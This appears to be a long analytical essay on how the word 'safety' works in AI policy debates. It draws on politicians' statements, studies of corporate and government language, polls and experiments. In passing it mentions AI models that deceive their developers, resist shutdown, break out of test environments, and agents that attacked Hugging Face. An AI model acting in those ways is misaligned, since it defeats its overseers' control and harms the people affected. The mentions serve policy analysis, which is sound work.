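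In the quoted words, Guo replies to the racing half of Amodei's essay without claiming that AI is harmless or that development should continue at full speed. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) similarly reports that China promotes cooperation while rejecting the idea that AI governance is a contest China must be prevented from winning. This complicates the third step of Amodei's plan, an agreement with authoritarian governments, because he justifies a limited slowdown to Americans by promising to preserve their lead, and Chinese officials can read that promise too. However, Guo was making a diplomatic statement, which gives little indication of what China would accept in private talks.

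Trump rejected the same proposal for nearly the opposite reason. According to TechRadar, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, and he blamed "very negative forces" for the opposition to AI. The Associated Press reported that he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Barack Obama wanted the public to have a say in the decisions, and Harris, now out of office, called for federal oversight and international agreements.

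Trump's position then changed. On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

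These statements are compatible if "guardrails" means precautions that reduce the United States' lead only slightly. Amodei sets a similar limit on pacing, though he thinks the lead allows much more of it than Trump thinks it does. The choice of Clayton also matters because an intelligence chief usually deals with foreign threats, while someone who fears that an American company will lose control of its own model needs an official with authority over that company.

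### Whether the rules deliver safety or only security

Singhal argues that the plans frontier companies write for themselves, and laws such as SB 53 that require those plans, provide security under the name of safety. The argument starts from standard definitions. The definition of safety comes from an international guide for writers of technical standards and is close to Habli's. In computing, security usually means enforcing a policy. The owner divides a system's possible states into permitted and forbidden ones, then builds mechanisms to keep it out of the forbidden ones.

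Singhal concludes that safety and security differ in three ways. Society sets the standard for safety, while a system's owner writes its security policy. Safety depends on the whole system, including users who behave foolishly in predictable ways, while security often covers only one component. Engineers can stop making a system safer once the remaining risk is tolerable, at least until conditions change, but security work against an attacker who adapts has no natural stopping point.

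Singhal illustrates the difference with guns. A gun is secure if its owner keeps it in a locked cabinet that nobody else can open, but whether people are safe from guns depends on the laws, training and habits of everyone who has a key. On this view, frontier companies have built the equivalent of the cabinet. They choose the thresholds, decide which safeguards are good enough and test whether the model stays within them. Those tests don't cover a hospital that connects the model to its patient records and whose staff trust its answers too much. Using one model everywhere adds another danger. Its copies share the same flaws, so five of them reviewing a medical case can all make a mistake that one of five doctors might have caught.

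California's SB 53 fits Singhal's description only in part, because legislators, who answer to voters, decided which harms count as catastrophic. But they did not specify how likely such a harm may be before a company must hold a model back, and they left the thresholds to developers. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to show reasonable care and avoid unreasonable risk. Courts apply these standards to the public's behaviour in general, and no company could have rewritten them. By Singhal's first contrast, SB 1047 was therefore closer to safety than SB 53, which Newsom signed.

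Singhal also cites the British renaming as an example of a government making the shift to security explicit, but this conflates two meanings of the word. The British government uses it to mean protecting the country from hostile states and criminals, while in Singhal's argument it means enforcing a policy that the developer wrote. A public institute that tests a company's model from outside, and publishes results the company may dislike, is not enforcing the company's policy.

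Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent. By that test, a company checking whether its model will deceive it or resist shutdown is doing safety work. Singhal counts the same check as security, because the company decided where the boundary lies. If both sides stopped using the two words, as Chalmers's method requires, they could agree about what the company did. Singhal would still object that the party whose conduct is in question also decides which risks the public must tolerate, an objection that does not depend on how the words are defined.

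Singhal accepts that a company's safeguards can reduce real risks and leaves open how well they work, so the argument cannot show that the present rules fail to protect people. But it does lead to a practical proposal that reports of AI incidents should establish who made the relevant decisions as well as what the model did. SB 53 requires the state's reporting system to collect the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. It does not require anyone to ask who set the model's goal, chose its safeguards or approved the test.

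## Studies that count and code the language of safety

A writer who traces a word's history through quotations can choose the ones that fit a thesis. Researchers reduce this problem by fixing a set of texts in advance and treating every text the same way. Some count words by computer. Others code the texts, which means reading each passage and labeling it from an agreed list. Four studies published in 2026 used such methods on texts about AI, and a fifth, from 2024, examined the community that made "AI safety" its own phrase. None set out to compare racing with pausing, so they bear on that dispute only indirectly.

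### What companies write about responsibility

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) coded 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation), took the top 25 results for each company, and finished collecting in July 2025. Most are opinion pieces or blog posts about new policies. Two researchers developed the labels by coding samples separately and comparing results, and one of them then coded the whole set. They used critical discourse analysis, a method of looking for ways a text makes somebody's power seem normal or deserved.

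De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility widely. Anthropic wrote that it could not do the work alone and invited researchers, policy experts and industry partners to help. Google wanted guidance from governments and civil society, and warned that users might trust a system too much. De and colleagues distinguish this responsibility for preventing future harm from accountability, the duty to explain and justify harm that has already happened. The companies wrote a great deal about responsibility but left it unclear who would face consequences when something went wrong. Google also advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, and Anthropic wanted any regulation to be "as surgical as possible".

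The companies also presented themselves as indispensable stewards. One example is the statement in OpenAI's Charter that it must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities. De and colleagues treat this as a claim to authority, while racers would treat it as a reason to lead. It can be both, since a company that says it must build AI to make it safe is also saying that outsiders can't do the job. But De and colleagues did not code for racing or pausing, so their results don't show how often companies gave safety as a reason to go faster or to stop.

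Their most useful example for that dispute is OpenAI's comparison of its ChatGPT release to a Rorschach test, in which people see different things in the same inkblot. People who expected AI to improve gradually saw the release as an opportunity to learn, while people who expected a sudden jump saw it as a reckless gamble. By that account, both groups could define safety the same way and disagree about the facts.

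The choice of search terms probably shaped some of the findings. De and colleagues searched for "responsibility", "accountability" and "mitigation", and then reported that responsibility, accountability and risk mitigation were core themes. The vagueness they found about accountability is more informative, because they searched for the term and still found little about who would bear the consequences. Even so, a company is unlikely to use a blog post to settle who pays for a harm, because contracts and courts do that.

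Some of the interpretations would also be hard to prove wrong. Google wrote that certain uses of AI could change society so much that it would be undemocratic to let companies set the standards. De and colleagues think this strengthens Google's authority, because treating those cases as exceptions leaves the company in charge of everything else. That may be true, but if a company bids for authority both when it claims power and when it admits its power should have limits, it's hard to imagine what it could say that would count against the thesis.

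They chose companies by the popularity of their chatbots, which left out those best known for open weights, such as Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. The collection therefore probably includes little of Zuckerberg's argument that safety depends on a balance of power. It also ended a month before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models. A company that gives its weights away can't easily claim that only it can guard them, so the finding about stewardship may describe companies with closed models better than the industry as a whole.

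### Counting "safe" and "ethics" at OpenAI

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counts words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. "Safe" and its forms rose from 24 uses in 2021 to 687 in 2024. "Ethics" and its forms never exceeded seven uses in a year and appeared in only 16 of the articles. The article that used "ethics" and its forms most announced that OpenAI had hired Uber's former chief ethics and compliance officer as a compliance officer.

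OpenAI's use of "safe" rose 29-fold from 2021 to 2024, but the company also grew much larger and had more to announce. The total amount of text it published probably grew less than 29-fold, which would mean the word did become more common. Wilfley and colleagues don't report how many articles or words OpenAI published each year, though, so readers can't calculate how often the word appeared relative to the total.

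Their other counts allow a rough check. They tracked nine terms in the web articles, but the count for "policy" is misleading because OpenAI used the word 143 times in 2017, mostly in the technical sense of the rule an AI system uses to choose its actions. The last column of the table gives "safe" as a share of all uses of the remaining eight terms: alignment, benefit humanity, ethics, governance, responsible, risk, safe and trustworthy.

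| Year | "Safe" | "Risk" | "Ethics" | "Safe" as a share of the eight terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 121 | 19 | 2 | 73% |
| 2020 | 27 | 9 | 1 | 60% |
| 2021 | 24 | 12 | 2 | 47% |
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 0 | 37% |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 1 | 51% |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 7 | 56% |
| 2025, to July | 322 | 199 | 3 | 52% |

By this measure, "safe" gained only nine percentage points between 2021 and 2024 and never returned to its 2019 share. "Risk" grew slightly faster over the same period, so OpenAI seems to have been using precautionary words more in general. The share has the opposite fault from the raw count, because it can't show a rise in all eight terms at once. An annual rate per thousand words would avoid both problems.

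The 2019 figure is high partly because OpenAI released Safety Gym that year, a set of simulated environments for testing AI systems, and every mention of the product added to the count. The 2025 figure covers only about half the year, which makes the drop look larger than it is. At the same pace, OpenAI would have reached between 550 and 640 uses by December, a modest fall from 2024.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI folded ethics into safety and alignment, favouring technical staff over social scientists and affected communities. They also find "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to protect a reputation without accepting any constraint. This doesn't fit their counts very well, since a company can't protect its reputation with a word it hardly uses. The accusation would make more sense about the word "safe", but they would need to show that OpenAI failed to do what it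 wrote. The low counts for "ethics" don't prove indifference either, because a company can write about discrimination or privacy without using the word.

Their comparison between audiences is stronger. Some form of "ethics" appeared in 31 of the 180 research publications they reviewed (17%), compared with 4% of the web articles. Two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI. The company's vocabulary therefore depended on its readers and co-authors, so its website may not be a reliable record of what its staff thought.

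The phrases around "safety" changed as well. Early articles contained phrases like "concrete safety problem", while articles from 2023 and 2024 referred to the company's safety and security committee, and those from 2025 to safety checks and safety testing. This shift from research questions to procedures doesn't establish concept creep, which is about the range of harms a word covers, because Wilfley and colleagues did not count harms.

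### Which words stand near "safety" in government texts

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025, to find which words tend to appear near "safety", or near *anquan* in the Chinese texts. Their program moved a 15-word window through each set of texts, one word at a time, and recorded which words appeared in it together.

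Common words often end up side by side by chance, so the program compared the observed overlap with the overlap that chance would produce:

score = log₂(observed share ÷ share expected by chance) ÷ −log₂(observed share)

Suppose there are 6,400 windows, and "safety" and "health" each appear in 400 of them. By chance they would share 25 windows. If they actually share 100, that is four times the expected number, and log₂ 4 is 2. Those 100 windows are 1 in 64 of the total, so the formula's denominator, −log₂(1/64), is 6 and the score is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. The score is 1 for two words that always appear together and 0 for two that overlap as often as chance predicts.

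In the European texts, the word most closely tied to "safety" was "health". In the American texts it was "robustness", an engineer's term for how well a system works under stress, and in the Chinese texts it was "stability". The mention counts in the table are estimated from the number of windows, except for "health", whose count Guo and Zhang report.

| Texts | Word | Score | Mentions of the word | Share of its windows that include "safety" or *anquan* |
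|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 0.517 | 83 | 73% |
| US | robustness | 0.383 | 1 | 93% |
| US | reliability | 0.342 | 1 | 80% |
| China | stability | 0.242 | about 9 | 95% |
| China | rights and interests | 0.225 | about 5 | 100% |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. In their view, the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make more reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that it makes international coordination fail even when everyone sincerely wants it. If they are right, the countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration agreed on much less than they appeared to.

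The American result can't support the claim that American officials think of safety as an engineering property. That claim rests largely on one mention each of "robustness" and "reliability," quite possibly in the same sentence. The window moves one word at a time, so each mention of a word falls into as many as 15 windows. Each of these two words appears in exactly 15, which means that the texts use it once.

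The evidence for the Chinese result is also thin, and its score can't be compared directly with the European one. *Anquan* appears in more than a third of the Chinese windows, so almost any word will often be near it by chance, which keeps the scores low. "Stability" is near *anquan* more consistently than "health" is near "safety", yet scores less than half as high. "Rights and interests" scores almost as well as "stability". Guo and Zhang acknowledge that link but still call *anquan* "operationally synonymous" with maintaining social order, a strong claim to base on about nine mentions of a word.

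The windows may also cover more text than they seem to. The published scores imply only about 7,400 windows for all the European texts, although the EU's AI Act alone is tens of thousands of words long. Guo and Zhang probably reduced the texts to a list of policy terms before moving the window through them. Two words counted as neighbours could then be several sentences apart in the original.

"Health" rests on far more mentions, but many come from the stock phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", which European lawmakers use repeatedly. Each repetition raises the score as if it were a new decision to link the words. Still, a stock phrase can reflect a real choice. The AI Act borrows much of its structure from European product law, which requires manufacturers to show that a machine or a toy is safe before selling it. Guo and Zhang also found that other terms that fit this approach,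 such as "conformity assessment", are central in the European texts, so they are probably right about the EU.

The choice of documents matters at least as much. Guo and Zhang name some of theirs, including the AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but give no full list. A binding product law, an order to federal agencies and a diplomatic proposal would have different vocabularies even if the same government had written all three. The US results would also depend on the year, since Trump's replacement order barely uses the word "safe", while California's SB 53 would put "catastrophic risk" among the most frequent terms.

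Even a perfect count of the words near "safety" would not show whether governments mean the same thing by it. Safety protects health, and robustness is a way to achieve safety, so a European and an American could use these different words and still share one idea of safety. A hospital's budget and its treatment guidelines use different terms around the word "patient", but both refer to the same people. A better test would be to give officials from all three governments the same cases, such as agents that break out of a test environment or a chatbot that insults a political leader, and ask them which are safety failures and why.

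### The community behind the phrase

Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the people who spread the vocabulary that rival companies and campaigns came to share, since word counts don't explain how that happened. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community grew out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the distant future has great moral importance) and research on threats to humanity's existence. They examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

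Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a reading group, finds the forums, decides to work on reducing AI risk and takes a job at a technology company building large language models. The student is a composite, but they say the story is close to a real career path. It also helps explain why racers and pausers sound alike, since the same books and forums can lead one reader to campaign for a halt and another to join a frontier company.

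In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, also committed large sums to the community through his cryptocurrency exchange's charitable fund. The exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, but Ahmed and colleagues say the community remains strong, with members throughout industry, universities and policy organisations.

How much influence this gives them is less certain. Wang credits the community's culture with driving much of today's research and policymaking. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, is more cautious. A bipartisan group of senators had just published an AI plan that drew attention for its focus on innovation, although it included a section on guarding against risks. Frazier takes that section as a sign of the community's political relevance, which is a weaker claim than that the community changed the plan. Less than a year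 later, the Trump administration had set aside the word "safety", so having members in the right offices had not secured the word a place in American policy.

Ahmed and colleagues chose to study only this community and not others, such as AI ethics researchers. Many academic fields have forums, prizes and career advice, so without a comparison it is hard to tell which of the community's practices are unusual. The fear is also older than the community. Wang traces it to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. The community built an organised field around that fear, with jobs and funding.

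### What the press wrote and what AI professionals thought

In October 2026, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans published the largest of these studies, *Method, Mind, and Morality*. It combines 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts with 57 interviews of people who worked with AI. They interviewed 30 people in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Thirteen took part both times.

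To analyze the texts, the researchers used a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and then looks for recurring themes. One theme in the Twitter posts was closest to the words "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out", and the researchers labelled it "Existential Risk". Their other labels include Bias, Fear, Misinformation, Job Replacement and Killer Robots.

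Anthis and colleagues print dozens of these themes. None is labelled "safety", and the word is not among the closest words to any of them. The researchers chose which themes to print, so this is only weak evidence. Still, it fits the earlier doubt about whether safety is a basic concept in Koselleck's sense, because journalists and Twitter users evidently had many other ways to discuss what might go wrong.

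The interviews help interpret what De and colleagues found about accountability. A salesman, called Simon in the study, described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", in which no one has full accountability or understands the whole process. Several developers thought people in their position should take responsibility, while many interviewees blamed the data. Paul, who had served on an ethics committee at a large international organisation, said it broke up because its members would not agree on any standard. Companies have an interest in being vague about who is responsible for a harm, but some of the vagueness probably reflects real confusion among the people who do the work.

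Some interviewees saw no conflict between caution and profit. Davood said that an untrustworthy model would be hard to sell. This resembles Altman's complaint about the "false dichotomy" between safety and capabilities, but Davood was speaking in a research interview and had no announcement to defend. One remark proves little, but it fits Bourke's point that people can sincerely hold a belief that suits their interests.

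Anthis and colleagues identify three main debates about AI: how developers should build it, whether it is a tool or something closer to a colleague, and whether to slow or accelerate its development. In the third debate, their interviewees tended to stress either risks or benefits, but not both. The researchers associate attention to risk with caution or slowing down, and attention to benefits with acceleration.

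The racing argument doesn't fit on that scale. A founder of Anthropic could accept every danger that a campaigner for a pause describes and still want to build quickly, because someone worse might get there first. A study that sorts people by whether they mention risks would therefore miss the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland, who both mention them often. Pacing doesn't fit neatly either, though it became prominent only after the study's data ended. The Twitter posts stop in April 2023, the interviews later that year and the newspaper articles in June 2024.

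Anthis and colleagues also suggest how a warning could produce the opposite of what its author wanted. A campaigner might say that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate the industry. As the message spreads, people shorten it to "superintelligence is coming", and investors see an opportunity. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a 2023 post in which Altman said that Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt, had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

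If Altman is right, arguments for extreme caution helped create one of the companies in the race. His 2015 emails to Musk fit this account because they start from the belief that nobody could stop AI. But his post is one person's recollection of a prominent opponent, and Anthis and colleagues say they did not measure whether frames affect how AI develops. Their texts and interviews are all in English, and they recruited participants through LinkedIn.

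### How to test whether the word affects decisions

These methods can show who uses the word "safety", which words they use with it and, in the interviews, how they explain their views. None of them shows how executives use the word when they meet to decide whether to release a model. Wilfley and colleagues ask other researchers to compare statements with practice, and the safety rules that frontier companies have written for themselves would make such a study possible.

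These rules require stronger safeguards or a delay when a model's score on a dangerous ability passes a set threshold. A model just above the threshold is nearly the same as one just below it, and customers would presumably pay about as much for either. For every model, researchers would record the score, the date training ended, the release date, who got access and what rivals released in the meantime. Suppose that models just below the threshold are released an average of 60 days after training ends, and those just above it after 100. The rule would then probably account for most of the extra 40 days, as Skinner would expect. Finding no jump at the threshold would favour Namier.

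Companies run many of these tests themselves and could adjust them until a model passes. Researchers could look for this too, because an unusual number of scores just below the threshold would suggest that companies were avoiding it. It would also suggest that the rule had some force, since companies have no need to avoid a threshold they can cross without consequences. The main difficulty is that there are few frontier models, so researchers would have to combine data from several companies and years.

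A jump at the threshold would show that a written rule matters, but executives might follow the same rule if it were about "reliability" or "legal risk". To isolate the effect of the word "safety", researchers would need drafts, minutes and messages from before each decision. They could then see whether anyone changed position after a colleague appealed to safety, or whether the word first appeared in the announcement. The emails from Musk's lawsuit are a small and biased sample of such records. The independent evaluators whom Amodei wants inside every frontier company could collect a much better sample, if the companies let them publish it.

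## Polls and experiments on how the public responds to the word

The public's response to the word "safety" gives companies and governments their main reason to claim it. Support for AI safety measures is very high when a poll question mentions no drawbacks. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July 2026 survey of 1,690 American adults, found that 89% supported requiring companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems.

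American leadership in AI is also popular when pollsters ask about it alone. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans rated its importance at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. In June 2026, 43% of the 3,488 adults in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) called it extremely or very important, and another 34% called it somewhat important. Racers and pausers can therefore both cite a majority. Pollsters have to ask about tradeoffs to find out which goal people would give up.

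### When safety has a price

In 2025, Gallup asked American adults whether the government should "maintain" its rules on data security and AI safety, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing those rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59% considered that lead important and still chose the rules over speed.

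Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American competitiveness in AI and had no obvious reason to want this result. But the wording favoured the rules, because respondents could either "maintain" them or accept "reducing" them in exchange for speed. Gallup also combined safety with data security, so someone worried only about stolen bank details would have picked the same answer as someone worried about extinction. It did not ask which rules people had in mind.

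Gallup's question did not mention a rival country. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI rules that might give China the lead. Swartz, who works for the firm, reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still preferred the rules, and that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Swartz gives no percentages for this question, so readers cannot tell how much mentioning China reduced support. The headline refers to "AI safety", but Swartz describes the choice as one about stricter rules.

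The AI Policy Institute, which advocates government oversight of AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11, 2026, and published every question in *AI Toplines* (2026). Two of the questions allow a rough comparison. When voters read that opponents objected to slower innovation and too much government control, 71% supported a bill requiring safety tests and 13% opposed it. When they read that opponents also warned that China would carry on "without restrictions", 55% supported shared international safety standards and 26% opposed them. The warning about China may account for some of this difference, but the policies differ too, and some voters may dislike international agreements.

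Poll sponsors can also choose which issues to pair with safety. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, commissioned a poll on AI guardrails and copyright. Jones (2026) reports in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that both were more popular than the view that American leadership over China in technology is important. The coalition's members include musicians and writers whose work AI threatens, so they gain if politicians treat copyright and guardrails as one popular cause.

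People who approve of safety may not vote on it. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Fear of AI also doesn't always lead people to favour restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, in which those who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support military uses of it. The researchers had expected the opposite. The survey can't establish why, but someone who thinks AI is dangerous may want their own army to have it.

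### How the alternatives change the answer

The AI Policy Institute also asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. The "standards" option would require companies to adopt safety measures and security standards. The "ban" would outlaw building AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. The last three rows of the table are about data centres in the voter's own community.

| Choice | Result | Not sure |
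|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | Standards 78%, no regulation 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | Standards 66%, ban 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% | 19% |
| No new data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | No new centres 57%, no rules 21% | 22% |
| No new data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | No new centres 38%, guardrails 47% | 15% |
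| Data centres with AI guardrails or with no AI rules | Guardrails 73%, no rules 6% | 20% |

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) concludes that voters prefer binding standards to every alternative. It says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the three general choices in the table include no counterarguments. The "no regulation" option makes users responsible for any illegal activity and doesn't mention medical progress or competition with China, so few advocates of light regulation would recognise it as their position.

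Both options offered safety, so the word can't explain why more voters chose standards than the ban. Voters apparently preferred the option that let development continue. Yet 82% of the same sample agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". That is close to a conditional ban, though only on systems smarter than humans. Support for restrictions of this general kind was 82% when voters could only agree or disagree, 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was standards. Campaigners for a pause and companies that prefer standards could both quote this survey accurately.

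Local data centres provide a clearer example, because the wording of the ban was identical both times. Among voters, 57% chose the ban over data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% chose it over data centres with guardrails. If people answered consistently, about 38% preferred a ban either way, and another 19% preferred guardrails but chose a ban when guardrails weren't offered. A newspaper could truthfully report that most voters would ban local data centres or that most would not. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans about new data centres in their area without offering either alternative, 49% were opposed, 21% were in favour and 30% were neutral.

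Safety may not explain all of the 19-point drop. The guardrails could also include transparency rules and job protections, such as retraining for workers, and some voters may have changed their answer because of the job protections. The AI Policy Institute nevertheless credited safety in its headline, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*.

The organisation also describes a test of question wording, in which support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions. The versions differ in policy as well as wording. For example, one is about government testing for national security risks, and another is about mandatory standards. All eight contain the word "safety", so the test can't measure the word's effect. In one version, both options were "safety standards", and voters still preferred standards set by the government to standards set by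 companies, by 62% to 24%.

### What experiments have found

Researchers can separate the effects of different parts of a question by randomly assigning people different versions. A conjoint experiment does this for several features at once by asking people to choose between invented proposals. Suppose proposal A is a national rule, written by government, to make people safer from AI, and proposal B is an international rule, written by technology firms, to encourage innovation. Someone who picks A may like its aim, its author or its national scope. But if a computer combines these features at random over thousands of choices, each aim appears about equally often with each author and scope, so the researchers can calculate how much more often people choose a proposal when its aim is safety.

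In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report an experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Before each set of three pairs, participants read a balanced account of benefits and risks.

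Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win, which means they won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This was roughly four times the effect of who wrote the rule or whether it was international. The figure understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, and a safety proposal facing another safety proposal wins half the time by definition. If *x* is the share that safety won when it faced innovation, then

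0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *x* = 0.56,

so *x* is about 0.61. That is a clear majority, but much smaller than Gallup's 80% to 9%. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since people in the conjoint experiment were also weighing two other features and could not answer "unsure".

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). It was about as strong for warfare as for the workplace, although fear of falling behind might be expected to matter most in warfare. People with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety. If executives and officials resemble them, the people who decide AI policy care somewhat less about safety than the public does.

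Lundgren and Tallberg set safety against innovation, a choice that neither camp in the AI debate would fully accept. A frontier company founder who argues for racing would say that innovation by careful developers is the way to keep people safe, but participants could not choose a proposal based on that view. The researchers also did not test other wordings of the safety aim, such as "protecting people from AI harms". The 12 points therefore measure the appeal of the goal as they described it, and it is unclear how much, if anything, the word "safety" contributed.

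An older experiment did test arguments for and against racing. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe told 2,000 American adults that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Some then read one of three short news articles. One urged the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead. The other two warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Everyone then rated two statements, one favouring more investment in military AI and the other favouring cooperation with China even if the United States lost some advantages.

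Only the article quoting Musk changed opinions. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, according to the main text, although the summary calls the decrease slight. The figure probably means about a quarter of a point on the answer scale. The article quoting Hawking warned of the same danger but had no detectable effect, so the result depends on details of the message and may be fragile. People also saw little conflict between military investment and cooperation, since support for the two was barely correlated (−0.05). Similarly, people in later polls wanted both safety rules and an American lead.

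Zhang and Dafoe also varied a word, though not "safety". They asked people whether AI, robots, or both required "careful management", and the wording made no detectable difference. More than eight in ten people agreed, which may have left little room for a change in wording to raise agreement further.

No later study seems to have repeated the arms-race experiment in the same form, but researchers have tested other messages. In an online experiment, the economist Brodeur and co-authors found that negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulation. The effect was similar whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) recommends that campaigners talk about everyday harms, such as damage to jobs and mental health, to win support for rules that would reduce AI risks more broadly. Neither paper isolates the effect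 of the word "safety".

In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, advises people who want AI to serve the public interest on how to describe it. It recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it has no human awareness. In interviews and focus groups, people who had worried about AI taking over seemed reassured by this description. FrameWorks welcomes the change because it wants people to think about biased data and discrimination instead. Someone worried about losing control of AI would object that a system doesn't need awareness to escape a test environment.

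The FrameWorks Institute ran the survey experiments behind this advice from July 2022 to March 2023, with 7,867 American adults. They began before ChatGPT was released and ended more than three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In each experiment, people were randomly assigned to read a short message for at least 30 seconds or to read nothing. The messages that appealed to a value used fairness, rights or justice, and none used safety. The research suggests that describing what AI is can affect which harms people worry about, so a test of the word "safety" would have to describe AI to everyone in the same way.

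### A direct test of the word

Few experiments on AI have varied the word "safety" itself. A direct test could use one sentence for each of the four arguments: the United States should stay ahead in AI, companies should pause training, developers should publish model weights, and developers should keep them private. Half the readers of each sentence would see it end with "for the sake of safety", and the other half would see "for the sake of progress". Both versions would include a reason because any reason might make a sentence more persuasive.

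If the safety ending raised support for all four policies by a similar amount, the word would be general praise that any camp could use. If it raised support only for the pause and closed weights, the public would already associate safety with restraint, and advocates of racing would find it harder to claim the word. If it made no difference, Stevenson's idea that a word carries approval to whatever it names would look doubtful in this case.

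The test would need about 1,600 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect on a policy that half of people support. Four policies with two endings each make eight groups, or nearly 13,000 people, slightly fewer than Lundgren and Tallberg recruited. Detecting that the word helps one policy five points more than another would take about twice as many people.

Researchers would also need to know whether a single reading can change anyone's mind. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people before and after they read a packet of texts about AI. To check whether one session could produce a detectable change, it gave one group articles about severe, large-scale risks. If even those articles had no effect, a null result for a single word would be very weak evidence that the word doesn't matter.

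In a second round, readers could see descriptions of two opposing policies together, such as staying ahead and pausing. The word safety would appear in one description, both or neither. This would be closer to the real debate, in which people hear the word from both camps. If the word helped a policy only when the other side didn't use it, each camp would have a reason to keep using it even though neither gained support when both did.

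## Whether one shared word keeps the disagreement inside one frame

Experiments on readers can measure whether the word "safety" persuades people, but not what racers and pausers would still disagree about if neither could use it. Chalmers's method of elimination can answer that question by having both sides restate their positions without the word, provided they also avoid close substitutes such as "secure" and "responsible". A full restatement has to specify five things that "safe" lets a speaker leave out: which harm they fear, who would cause it, what they compare it with, what period they have in mind, and who should decide.

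A dispute can pass this test and still be narrow if everyone in it takes the same things for granted. The easiest way to find those assumptions is to listen to people who reject them.

### The four arguments without the word

| Argument | Harm feared | Who would cause it | Compared with | Period | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | People lose control of AI, or a dictatorship uses it to dominate | A careless company or a hostile state | That company or state building it first | The next few years | The leading companies and their governments |
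| Pause | People lose control of AI, perhaps fatally for everyone | Any developer, including a careful one | Nobody building it yet | Until someone knows how to control it, perhaps decades | Governments, with scientists and the public |
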